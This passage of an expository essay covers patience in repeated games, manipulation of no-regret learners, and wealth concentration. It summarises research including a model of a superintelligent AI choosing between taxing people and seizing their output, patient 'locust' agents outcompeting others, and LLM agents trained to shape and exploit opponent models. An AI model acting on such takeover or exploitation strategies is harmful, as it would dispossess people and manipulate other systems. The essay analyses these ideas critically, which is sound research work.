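Reputation also requires opponents to see what the planner does. Levine and Fudenberg point out that their result needs modification when the players don't move simultaneously, because two different strategies may then look the same to an opponent. For instance, a seller can't prove the quality of its goods to customers who never buy any. When opponents see actions only imperfectly, reputation is temporary, because they eventually work out whether the player is really committed. *Reputation Effects*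 (Mailath, 2007) discusses this result alongside the guarantee for patient players.

### What changes when both sides are patient

An opponent that cares only about the current round has no reason to take a loss to test a threat, but a patient one can accept a price war now if the chain store may give in later.

In Kreps and Wilson's second model, one competitor repeatedly decides whether to enter the same market, and the chain is also unsure whether the competitor would enter even if a price war were certain. Both sides now have a reputation to protect, so each can keep fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, although both lose money while the fight lasts. Against another planner, patience may therefore lead to a long and expensive conflict.

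Later work found that it also matters how much more patient the planner is than its opponent. In 1993, the economist Klaus Schmidt studied games of conflicting interests, in which the planner's best commitment holds its opponent to the lowest payoff anyone can force on it. He showed that the planner can get nearly its full commitment payoff even against a long-lived opponent, if the planner is sufficiently more patient than the opponent.

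In 1997, the economists Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas reached a much less favourable result for equally patient players. They studied games where both players like the same outcome best and one of them might be committed to the action that leads to it. Even there, when both are very patient and the chance of commitment is small, that player can end up with little more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it. The opponent may expect the committed action in the current round and still not give the best reply to it, because it must also consider how its reply will affect later rounds.

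In zero-sum games, a difference in patience may have no effect. *Equilibrium Outcomes of Repeated Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (Carmona and Carvalho, 2013) considers players with different discount factors who repeat the same zero-sum game. In any subgame-perfect outcome, they play a Nash equilibrium of the single game in every round, just as they would if they met only once. Neither can reward the other for giving something up, because whatever one gains in a round the other loses. This result doesn't apply to the Othello novice or the chess program that takes the bait, because their early moves change the position they face later and they also make mistakes.

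### Cooperation requires patience from both sides

The standard model of cooperation between self-interested players is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect and get 1.

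When the game repeats indefinitely, the players can agree to cooperate until someone defects and then to defect forever. A player with a discount factor of g that keeps to the agreement gets 3 points in every round, which is worth 3/(1−g). If it defects, it gets 5 points now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + g/(1−g). It therefore gains nothing by defecting if

3/(1−g) ≥ 5 + g/(1−g)

Multiplying both sides by 1−g gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4g, so g must be at least 0.5. For other payoffs, the threshold is the gain from defecting once (here 5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoff from defecting and the payoff after cooperation ends (here 5 − 1).

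No agreement can sustain full cooperation below this threshold, because permanent defection is already the worst punishment available. Milder punishments require more patience. Tit for tat, for example, copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. If a player defects once against it and then starts copying too, that player's payoffs alternate between 5 and 0. Steady cooperation is at least as good as this only if g is at least two thirds.

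Suppose a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 meets a player with a discount factor of 0.3. To the short-horizon player, cooperating is worth about 4.3 points and defecting about 5.4, so it defects. The planner expects this and defects too. Each gets 1 point per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. They score equally, but both do worse because the short-horizon player is impatient, and the planner can't prevent this by being more patient.

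The planner may instead be able to get cooperation by sharing its points. Suppose it gives the short-horizon player 1 point at the end of every round in which that player cooperates, and stops for good after any defection. The short-horizon player now gets 4 points per round by cooperating, which it values at about 5.7 points in total, so it no longer gains by defecting. The planner keeps 2 points per round, still better than 1, and has a reason to continue giving the extra point because it values future rounds. The short-horizon player gets twice as much as the planner, the opposite of what happens in Rubinstein's bargaining.

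Patience can also help a player exploit its rival in this game, since some strategies can extort a larger share from a rival that simply adapts to them. If both players know which round is the last, Selten's backward reasoning applies again, so two perfectly rational players defect from the start. They can still cooperate if they don't know when the game will end.

### Would a dominant AI take less if it were patient?

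Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies the same calculation to an AI far stronger than people. The AI gives no weight to human welfare but wants something that people produce, such as zinc. In the version closest to the Prisoner's Dilemma, people can neither punish the AI nor escape from it. The AI could trade with them, but it never does, because taking the zinc is more profitable.

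What remains is how much to take. The AI can seize everything at once and gain S. People then have little reason to keep producing, and it can take only s in each later period. Alternatively, it can tax them lightly enough that they keep producing, and gain T in every period. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger than s. With a discount factor of d, the AI prefers taxation if

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

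Suppose an AI can either tax people for a payoff of 3 in every period, or take everything for a payoff of 5 now and only 1 in each later period. Taxing is at least as good if the AI's discount factor, the weight it gives the next period relative to the current one, is 0.5 or higher. This is the same threshold as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would therefore tax people, and one with a discount factor of 0.3 would take everything. The economist Mancur Olson had earlier used similar reasoning about human rulers, who gain more from a productive population if they expect to stay in power.

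People have more protection in Thompson's other scenarios. If they can move to a rival AI's territory, the local AI has a reason to take less so that they stay. If the AI has only one chance to take anything, people can produce just enough to live on until it pays in advance for more. It will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome therefore occurs only if the AI is short-sighted and people can neither punish it nor leave.

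Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and backups could preserve it, but this is a weak reason. A long life lets an AI collect later rewards, but its goal determines how much it values them, and developers could build a very durable AI that cares only about its current task. An AI that expects a rival to replace it soon may also act impatiently, even if it values later rewards.

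The assumption that T is larger than s matters even more. Thompson defends it with comparative advantage. Even if the AI could produce zinc more efficiently than people, it might leave the work to them because it has more valuable uses for its computing power. But if it could build machines that made better use of the same mines, it might earn more by removing people than by taxing them.

Patience would then have the opposite effect. Suppose the AI gains only 2 in the first period of a takeover, but its machines bring in 4 in every later period. Taxing people still brings in 3 each period. The AI now prefers to seize everything if d is above 0.5, so a patient AI takes over while an impatient one settles for taxes. Thompson does consider an AI that needs nothing from people and might harm them as a side effect of other projects. He suggests that people could pay it to limit the damage if both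 sides could enforce the terms, but such an AI may have little use for their payment.

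## How can a planner steer a rival that only learns from past rewards?

The chain store's reputation worked because its competitors tried to predict what it would do next. Many programs don't try to predict their rivals. An automated bidder in an online auction may just record how much each possible bid would have earned so far and favour the bids with the best record. That record depends on the seller's past behaviour, so a seller that plans ahead can influence the program's later bids by choosing which bids pay off now.

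### How a no-regret learner chooses

A learner's regret after T rounds is the total that its best single action would have earned, minus the total it actually earned:

Regret = max over b of Σₜ u(aₜ, b) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Here aₜ and bₜ are the planner's and the learner's actions in round t, and u is the learner's payoff. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the planner does, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

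A standard algorithm of this kind, Multiplicative Weights, keeps a running total S for each action, which is what that action would have earned if the learner had played it in every round. The learner then chooses action b with probability

P(b) = exp(ηS_b) / Σ_c exp(ηS_c)

where η, the learning rate, sets how strongly it reacts to differences between the totals. Suppose there are two actions and η is 0.1. If one action's total is 10 points higher, the learner chooses it 73% of the time. If the lead grows to 50 points, it does so more than 99% of the time. Algorithms that almost always choose an action whose past total is at or near the top are called mean-based, and they include several of the most widely used no-regret algorithms.

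Regret has a weakness as a measure when the other player reacts, because it holds the planner's moves fixed even though the planner might have moved differently if the learner had. Suppose a no-regret learner plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section against tit for tat. In any round, defecting earns more than cooperating against whatever move tit for tat makes, so the learner learns to defect almost always. Tit for tat then defects too, and the learner averages about 1 point per round instead of the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

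### Securing the Stackelberg value

A planner can benefit from a no-regret learner without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that the planner can average very close to its Stackelberg value over a long enough game, provided the learner has no action that it could always replace without loss. The planner only has to repeat its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly to make the desired reply strictly the learner's best.

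In the earlier supplier and buyer example, the supplier could randomly deliver high quality 40% of the time. A large order then earns the buyer 0.8 points on average and a small order 0.6, so each small order adds 0.2 points to its regret. If the buyer's algorithm limits its regret to 40 points over 1,000 rounds, it can place at most about 200 small orders. The supplier earns 3.6 points from a large order and 1.6 from a small one, so it averages at least 3.2 points per round, compared with 2 in the equilibrium of the single game.

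Regret limits for standard algorithms typically grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so the limit over 100,000 rounds would be about 400 points. The buyer could then place small orders in at most 2% of rounds, and the supplier would average at least 3.56 points per round. The buyer gets about 0.8 points per round, less than the 1 it would get in equilibrium. It learns to place large orders from its own results, so unlike the chain store's competitors, it doesn't need to suspect that the supplier has committed to anything.

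### Building up a lead and then switching

Against a mean-based learner, the planner can sometimes do even better by changing its behaviour partway through. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game. The planner chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and the planner's payoff is listed first. The learner's payoff for Top and Left is 0.01 here, but it can be any small positive number.

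| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which would earn the planner 2 points. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the planner loses 2 points per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 points whichever column the learner picks. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

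Suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500 against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total past reward.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 506 | −1 | −494 | 0 | Right |
| 999 | −494 | −1 | 0 | Right |

During the first half, the learner plays Left and the planner earns nothing, but Mid falls 500 points behind. When the planner switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within a few rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best reply in every round, but it needs all 500 remaining rounds to catch up. Meanwhile, the planner earns 2 points per round, or about 990 in total.

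Real no-regret algorithms choose less predictably than this. Left's advantage is so small that Multiplicative Weights would often play Right during the first half, and the planner could lose several hundred points over 1,000 rounds as a result. Deng and colleagues prove that these losses become negligible in a long enough game, so the planner's average approaches 1 point per round.

The learner finishes with about 0 points, the same as it would get if the planner played its Stackelberg strategy. The example therefore shows that the planner gains, but not that the learner ends up worse off. The learner missed nearly 500 points by playing Right instead of Mid in the second half, but it probably couldn't have collected them for long, because a planner that saw it choosing Mid would have stopped playing Bottom.

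### A seller that starts by giving its goods away

The learner can lose a great deal when the planner gains at the learner's expense. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. In the paper's example, the item's value to the buyer varies randomly between rounds. It is worth 1/4 in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

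The seller can do better by letting the buyer bid either 0 or 1. A bid of 0 never wins, while a bid of 1 wins the item for free in the first 600 rounds and at a price of 1 in the last 600. For each of the three values, the buyer separately tracks its total past reward from bidding 1, and it bids 1 as long as that total is positive.

| Value to buyer | Gain per free round | Loss per paid round | When the buyer stops |
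|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | At the end |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | After round 800 |

From round 601 through round 800, the buyer pays 1 every round, which earns the seller 200. After that, the buyer buys only when the item is worth at least 1/2, which is about half the time, and the seller earns another 200. The total of 400 is a third more than the best fixed price would earn.

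The seller can take almost all of the 600 that the item is worth to the buyer over the 1,200 rounds by adding more possible bids and timing the free and expensive periods separately for each. At a fixed price of 1/4, the seller would have earned 300 and the buyer would have kept the other 300.

Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer who keeps paying 1 for something worth 1/2 doesn't know the seller's plan and has no obvious way to tell whether the high prices are permanent or a temporary anomaly, so the behavior is less foolish than it may seem. As evidence that the problem matters in practice, they cite research by Nekipelov and colleagues, which found that bidding for advertisements on the search engine Bing was largely consistent with no-regret learning.

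The buyer can limit the damage by never bidding more than the item is worth to it. The seller then can't lure it into the 600-round trap, but can still profit by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it later. In the same example, this earns the seller 350, more than the best fixed price would earn but less than the 400 from giving the item away first.

### Learners that are harder to exploit

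The learner in the table game had almost no regret, because no single action would have done noticeably better over all 1,000 rounds. But it could have gained nearly 500 points by playing Mid in the rounds where it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner avoids this kind of mistake, because for each action it uses, no single replacement would have done noticeably better in the rounds where it chose that action.

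Deng and colleagues prove that a planner can't average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. The same limit applies against an ordinary no-regret learner that has only two actions, because such a learner also has no swap regret. A supplier facing the buyer who chooses between small and large orders therefore can't average more than 3.67 points per round, even by changing its strategy over time. The limit also applies against any no-regret learner in games where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, such as zero-sum games.

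*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that the learner needs this stronger property to be protected in every game. For any algorithm that can suffer swap regret of R, the paper constructs a game in which a planner earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value would give it over all rounds. Because the game is designed to exploit that algorithm, the result doesn't mean that a planner could gain this much in an ordinary market.

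A learner with private information is harder to protect from exploitation. Braverman and colleagues' buyer kept a separate record for each value the item could have. It had only two possible bids, so it had almost no swap regret within each record. But because the records were separate, the buyer kept paying when the item was worth 1/2 even after it had learned to stop when it was worth 1/4. This let the seller earn more than the best fixed price would have. Braverman and colleagues design an algorithm that prevents this by also checking whether the buyer would have done better by acting as if the item were worth less. Against a buyer that uses this algorithm, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

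The planner's position can also weaken when it faces several learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 point if they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The planner earns 1 point from one outcome and nothing from the other. If the learners start with the outcome that is worthless to the planner, neither would earn more by switching alone, so they stay there and the planner gets nothing, although its Stackelberg value is 1. That value assumes the learners settle on the outcome the planner prefers. In a second example, the planner averages −1/3, which is less than the 0 it would get if the learners chose the equilibrium worst for it. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee that holds even if the learners coordinate their actions in the way that hurts the planner most.

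### What the planner has to know and compute

Finding the best way to manipulate a learner can be extremely difficult, even when the planner knows the learner's algorithm. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) consider a planner that knows both sides' payoffs and faces a learner using Multiplicative Weights. They show that a fast method for finding nearly optimal plans in every such game would also solve a hard version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no such method exists. In some games, any fast method would then fall short of the best plan by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round doesn't become negligible over time.

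This is a worst-case result about games that get larger as they get longer. Researchers have found efficient strategies for auctions, for contracts and for games where each side has two actions. A planner that can't find the best plan can instead repeat its Stackelberg strategy, which doesn't require predicting the learner's next move.

Even that requires some idea of the learner's payoffs. Without it, the planner has to try different strategies and watch the responses, and a mean-based learner responds slowly once the reward totals for its actions have grown far apart. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found games in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions available to the planner.

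Handina and colleagues ask how much a planner gains from advice about the learner, such as a simulator that predicts its behaviour or an estimate of its payoffs. With a good enough simulator, the number of rounds the planner needs grows only polynomially in a large class of games. A planner with data on a rival AI, or a copy to experiment on, might therefore learn to exploit it much sooner.

The advice may be wrong, however. In a game where each side has two actions, the planner can test it quickly. If the advice is to play the first action 70% of the time, the planner can try playing it slightly more and slightly less often. If the rival responds differently in the two cases, the true threshold at which it switches actions lies between them. In larger games, checking the advice can take about as long as finding a good strategy without it. Handina and colleagues prove that no method can both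 always get close to the Stackelberg value when the advice is good and guarantee the planner no regret when it is bad.

In one simulation, park rangers were the planner and tried to catch elephant poachers. The rangers' algorithm improved its results when it was given the poachers' true payoffs, but switched to a safer strategy that ignored the payoffs when they were wrong.

### Extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma

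A planner can also exploit an adaptive rival by following a fixed rule that responds only to the previous round. The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson discovered a family of such rules for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their paper, *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), shows that these rules let one player force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does.

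With the payoffs from the previous section, mutual defection gives each player 1 point. An extortioner might make sure that its average gain above this level is three times its rival's:

planner's average − 1 = 3 × (rival's average − 1)

The following rule achieves this.

| What happened last round | Chance that the planner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13, or about 85% |
| Only the planner cooperated | 1/2 |
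| Only the rival cooperated | 7/26, or about 27% |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the rival always defects, the planner soon stops cooperating for good, and both average 1 point per round. If the rival always cooperates, the planner cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds. The rival then averages about 1.91 points and the planner about 3.73, which are gains of 0.91 and 2.73 over the 1 point each gets when the rival always defects. A rival that adjusts its strategy to raise its own average will therefore cooperate more and more, and the planner will gain three times as much as the rival does. The rival still averages less than the 3 points it would get if both always cooperated.

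Whether extortion succeeds depends on how the rival learns. Press and Dyson's adapting rival compares the long-run results of whole strategies, so it learns that cooperating earns it more points. A no-regret learner that compares single moves would instead learn to defect, as it did against tit for tat, and the extortioner would get only 1 point.

A rival that understands the rule can also refuse to cooperate until the planner offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a prize and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer.

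They also argue that a longer memory gives no advantage against such a rule. Because the extortioner's next move depends only on the last round, any strategy with a longer memory has a one-round equivalent that would produce the same average scores. This applies to an endless game against a player who never changes its rule. A longer memory could still help a player work out what kind of opponent it faces, or notice that the opponent has changed its behaviour.

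A strategy with a short memory can still be part of a long-term plan. The extortioner's rule uses only one round of memory, but somebody had to choose that rule for its effect on the whole game.

Biologists soon questioned how well extortion would do in a population. When two extortioners of this kind meet, each demands three times the other's gain, which is possible only if both gain nothing. They average 1 point each, while two cooperative players average 3. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often and their advantage disappears. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) adds that extortioners able to recognise each other would benefit only briefly, because other strategies would evolve to evade recognition.

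*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion for a single population, where extortion can't last but may help cooperation emerge. Extortion has better prospects when the players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it. It can then emerge in the slower-evolving population, while the faster one adapts to it. A planner facing a single AI is closer to this second case because it doesn't have to play against copies of itself.

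Experiments with people have produced mixed results. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, paired volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners outscored every person they played, but earned less than the generous players did. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, even though this reduced their own earnings too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortioners earned more than generous players when the game ran long enough and people were told they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may have been less inclined to punish a machine for unfairness, or may have needed more time to learn that cooperating paid better.

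### Training an AI to shape its opponent

In machine learning, choosing actions for their effect on what another player learns to do is called opponent shaping. An early method from 2018, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), changes the quantity that an agent tries to improve. An ordinary learning agent with strategy x adjusts it to increase its payoff V(x, y), taking its opponent's strategy y as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

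V(x, y + Δy)

where Δy is the opponent's next learning step, which depends partly on x. When two LOLA agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they learned to play tit for tat. But LOLA has to know how its opponent learns, and it looks only one learning step ahead.

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), introduced in 2022, treats a whole series of games, including the opponent's learning between them, as a single larger game. One part of the agent plays each game while another adjusts its strategy to maximise the total reward over the series. The agent doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule, because it can observe how the opponent's behaviour changes.

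Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted this idea to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, chose between two actions in each round. One, the ordinary learner, saw the result of the previous round and updated its parameters after each 20-round game to increase its score. The other, the planner, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after every five games, to maximise its total score over all five. Its training therefore rewarded it for how its actions affected what its opponent learned.

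Each pair trained for 200 to 300 cycles, then played 100 test games. The table gives average points per round, mostly over five repetitions of the experiment.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Planner | Planner's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

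In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner began by cooperating often, then cut back sharply. It held its cooperation at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, then slowly reduced it further. By the end, the opponent cooperated almost all the time, while the planner almost always defected. The planner earned more this way than it could have with any Press-Dyson extortion strategy.

In Chicken, each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both do badly if neither swerves. The planner quickly learned to go straight, and its opponent learned to swerve. When two ordinary learners played each other, either could end up swerving.

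The opponent could have avoided its worst losses without any long-term planning. Always defecting would have earned it at least 1 point per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, choosing at random would have averaged 0. A true no-regret learner would have done about as well over a long game. The opponent, a trained language model, did much worse, so the theoretical guarantees for no-regret learners don't automatically apply to an AI trained to increase its score.

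Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the planner won only because it had more information. They gave one of two ordinary learners a similar record of past outcomes, but that alone didn't produce the effect. The planner also succeeded against opponents that started with roughly a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of cooperating, averaging at least 3.95 points against each.

Shaping helped both sides in Stag Hunt. Two players who hunt a stag together earn the most, but a player who hunts a hare is sure of a smaller reward. Without a planner, 90% of the runs ended with both players hunting hares. When one player was a planner, both learned to hunt stags and their scores roughly tripled. The planner's best outcome was also its opponent's best outcome, so it had nothing to gain by exploiting the opponent.

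These results come from a small model playing simple games with one-word choices, and the planner trained against the same opponent it later faced. Larger models that can negotiate in words might be easier or harder to shape. The method also requires the opponent to keep learning from its encounters with the planner. If a company fixed its model's parameters before deployment, a rival couldn't change them through play, although its messages might still influence the model's responses within a conversation. A company that regularly retrained its model on records of past negotiations would give a patient rival more opportunity to shape it.

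## Does the side that saves and invests end up with the resources?

A planner can get ahead of a rival without influencing it. If the planner spends less than its rival and invests the rest, its share of their combined wealth will grow for as long as both keep what they earn.

Suppose two agents each start with 100 units of wealth and earn 5% a year. The saver reinvests everything. The spender uses up 4% of its wealth each year, so its wealth grows by only 1%.

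| Year | Saver's wealth | Spender's wealth | Saver's share | Spender's total spending so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 50 | 1,147 | 164 | 87% | 258 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 270 | 98% | 682 |

The spender makes no mistakes and gets richer every year, but the saver's wealth grows about 4% a year faster. The rate of return makes little difference to each side's share of the total. If both earned 10% a year, the saver would still hold about 86% of the total after 50 years. A head start for the spender only delays the result. A saver that began with 1% of the total would own half of it after about 118 years.

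### Ramsey's two classes

The saver in the example never spends anything, but economists have studied the more realistic case where everyone wants to spend eventually and some are more patient than others. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) considered families that last forever and discount the future at different rates. At an interest rate of r, one unit saved today becomes 1 + r units next year, which a family with a discount factor of g values at g(1 + r) units today. The family keeps saving as long as g(1 + r) is above 1, which at 5% interest means g must be above about 0.952. A family with a g of 0.97 builds up wealth, while one with a g of 0.94 runs its wealth down and then borrows.

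Ramsey also assumed that some finite income, x₁, would give any family all the satisfaction it could possibly get, which he called bliss, and that nobody could survive on less than x₂. When the economy stops changing, families patient enough to save at the going interest rate must have reached bliss, or they would still be saving. All the others must have fallen to subsistence, or they would still be cutting their spending. If m of the n families are patient enough, total income is

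mx₁ + (n − m)x₂

This has to match what the economy produces with its existing capital, and the interest rate has to match what one more unit of capital would add to output. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level."

In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), Becker proved a version of this conjecture without the bliss point. In his steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Suppose one household has a discount factor of 0.96 and another has 0.94. The first will keep its savings if they earn at least 4.2% a year, but the second needs 6.4%. The first keeps saving until there is so much capital that the return falls to 4.2%, by which point the second has spent all its savings. Discount factors of 0.96 and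 0.959 would lead to the same steady state, but reaching it would take much longer.

In Becker's model, the less patient households keep their wages because they can't borrow against future earnings, as *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* explains. In Ramsey's version they can, and they borrow until they have just enough left to live on after paying the interest.

Diminishing returns make the division of wealth more extreme, even though they stop the saver's wealth from growing forever. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that if the interest rate never changed, every sufficiently patient household would grow richer without limit. When returns fall as capital accumulates, the interest rate eventually becomes too low for any but the most patient household to find saving worthwhile.

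### Which traders survive in a market

Patience is less useful to an investor who is wrong about what will happen. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, worked out how much error a patient trader can afford. In their model, one of several possible events occurs in each period, and traders buy assets that pay out only if a particular event happens. Each trader has a survival index:

s = log(g) − Σ p log(p/q)

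Here p is the true probability of each event and q is the probability the trader gives it. The sum measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth, and equals 0 if they are exactly right. Blume and Easley prove that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning its consumption shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the event is a fair coin toss. An impatient trader (g = 0.96) knows that the coin is fair, while a patient one (g = 0.99) thinks it favours heads.

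| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient, correct | 0.96 | 50% | −0.041 |
| Patient, slightly wrong | 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |
| Patient, badly wrong | 0.99 | 70% | −0.097 |

The patient trader outlasts the trader with correct beliefs if it believes the chance of heads is 60%, but loses its wealth if it believes the chance is 70%. The advantage changes sides at about 62%. A planner with a long horizon and a poor model of the world can therefore lose its wealth to a short-sighted rival that forecasts better.

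The result requires complete markets, in which traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event, and an economy whose total resources don't grow too quickly. Under these conditions, a trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect whether it survives. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) analyses a growing economy, in which survival depends on attitude to risk as well as patience and accuracy.

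In incomplete markets, where traders can't insure against every risk, a trader with mistaken beliefs may come out ahead. Blume and Easley mention an example in which an overly optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate as a result. Impatient traders with false beliefs can also survive in these markets. Real markets are incomplete, so the survival index is better evidence for a general tendency than for what will happen to any particular trader.

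### Will agents with long views take over?

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader version of the argument in *Long Views Are Coming*. He describes history as a competition between organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future, but says almost all of their behaviour has been short-term. Animals plan for the length of a chase, farmers learned to plan a year ahead by saving grain for winter and seed for spring, and modern organisations can plan modestly a few years ahead. Hanson argues that if competition continues for long enough, it should produce units that care about the distant future and can plan for it effectively, and that these should eventually dominate.

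Hanson welcomes this because he thinks people currently neglect the future and tolerate avoidable extinction risks. He also thinks it would help if each nation, firm or family tried to take a longer view for its own benefit.

His history gives some reason to doubt that this will happen soon. After a very long period of selection, the best planners still plan only a few years ahead. Hanson blames the poor quality of long-term plans and suspects that the people who make them have weak incentives to get them right. The author of a fifty-year plan may retire before anyone finds out that it has failed, and so avoid the career damage that a failed five-year plan can cause. He suggests prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as one way to reward better forecasts. In Blume and Easley's terms, an organisation could have a very high discount factor and still vanish because its forecasts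 were too inaccurate.

Even if Hanson is right that patient agents will win, they may not use the resources well. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what happens when some agents value growth for its own sake. His example is a "locust-like" agent that only wants to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy's resources to travel to the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to do something with the galaxy, even if only to turn it into paperclips, wouldn't make that trade.

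An agent with some further purpose can save as much as the locust for a long time and start spending later. In the compounding example, someone who wanted to spend everything in year 100 could match the saver exactly until then. The locust gains an advantage only if destroying resources makes it faster or stronger, or if the competition never ends, so there is never a safe time to stop saving. Carlsmith presents the locust as a case where the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals, might fail.

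Two ordinary competitors in a wasteful race could both gain by agreeing to slow down. Carlsmith points out that such an agreement wouldn't work with a locust, because it likes the race. The remaining option is to stop such agents from arising or growing, perhaps through limits on expansion and military power. He thinks the best futures probably require some such restrictions, but he worries that whoever enforces them could become oppressive or prevent useful change.

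Locusts may not have the advantage Carlsmith describes. He says it depends partly on the physics of space travel, in which he isn't an expert, and he admits that choosing the most troublesome values imaginable is "a little cheat-sy". But he also thinks there may be a general pressure toward such values, since agents that come to value power or growth for its own sake may compete better than those that treat it as a means to something else.

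### Taxes, seizure and death

All of these arguments depend on savers keeping most of what they accumulate, but governments can tax some of it away. Suppose a government taxes the 5% return in the first example at 40%, which takes 2% of each agent's wealth every year. If it spends the money elsewhere, the saver's wealth grows by 3% a year while the spender's shrinks by 1%, so the saver's share still approaches 100%.

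The outcome changes if the government pays the tax revenue out to households. Carroll and Young (2018) distinguish between paying the revenue from a capital income tax to every household and paying it only to those that live on wages. In the two-agent example, if the government splits the revenue equally and the spender still uses up 4% of its wealth each year, the saver's share settles at about 81%. If the spender gets all the revenue, each ends up with half. Redistribution can therefore permanently stop the concentration of wealth, as long as the saver doesn't become powerful enough to abolish the tax.

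Someone might also seize the saver's wealth. If the saver has a 1% chance of losing everything each year, it will probably have done so within 69 years. A saver that expects this has a reason to spend sooner, as does a patient player whose game may end early. The risk may rise as the saver gets richer and becomes a more attractive target.

A rival could use violence early, before the saver's lead becomes too large to overcome. The saver would then have to use part of its wealth for defence. The amount depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in space, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy only about 20% of the future's value. If defence takes few resources, a slow-growing agent can keep what it already has, even next to a much richer neighbour.

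Death also breaks up fortunes. Ramsey considered a second society, where people don't care about their heirs and start their working lives with no capital. Patient people save when young and spend their savings before they die. On average they hold more wealth than impatient people, but they never end up with everything, because each generation starts from nothing. Even when parents leave their wealth to their children, an impatient heir may spend it. A company or an AI could avoid this problem only if both its wealth and its patience lasted.

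New arrivals can have a similar effect. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add a stream of new agents who live forever but start with no wealth. In some cases the most patient agents still own all the capital, but in others the less patient keep some of it.

### Whether a smaller share is a loss

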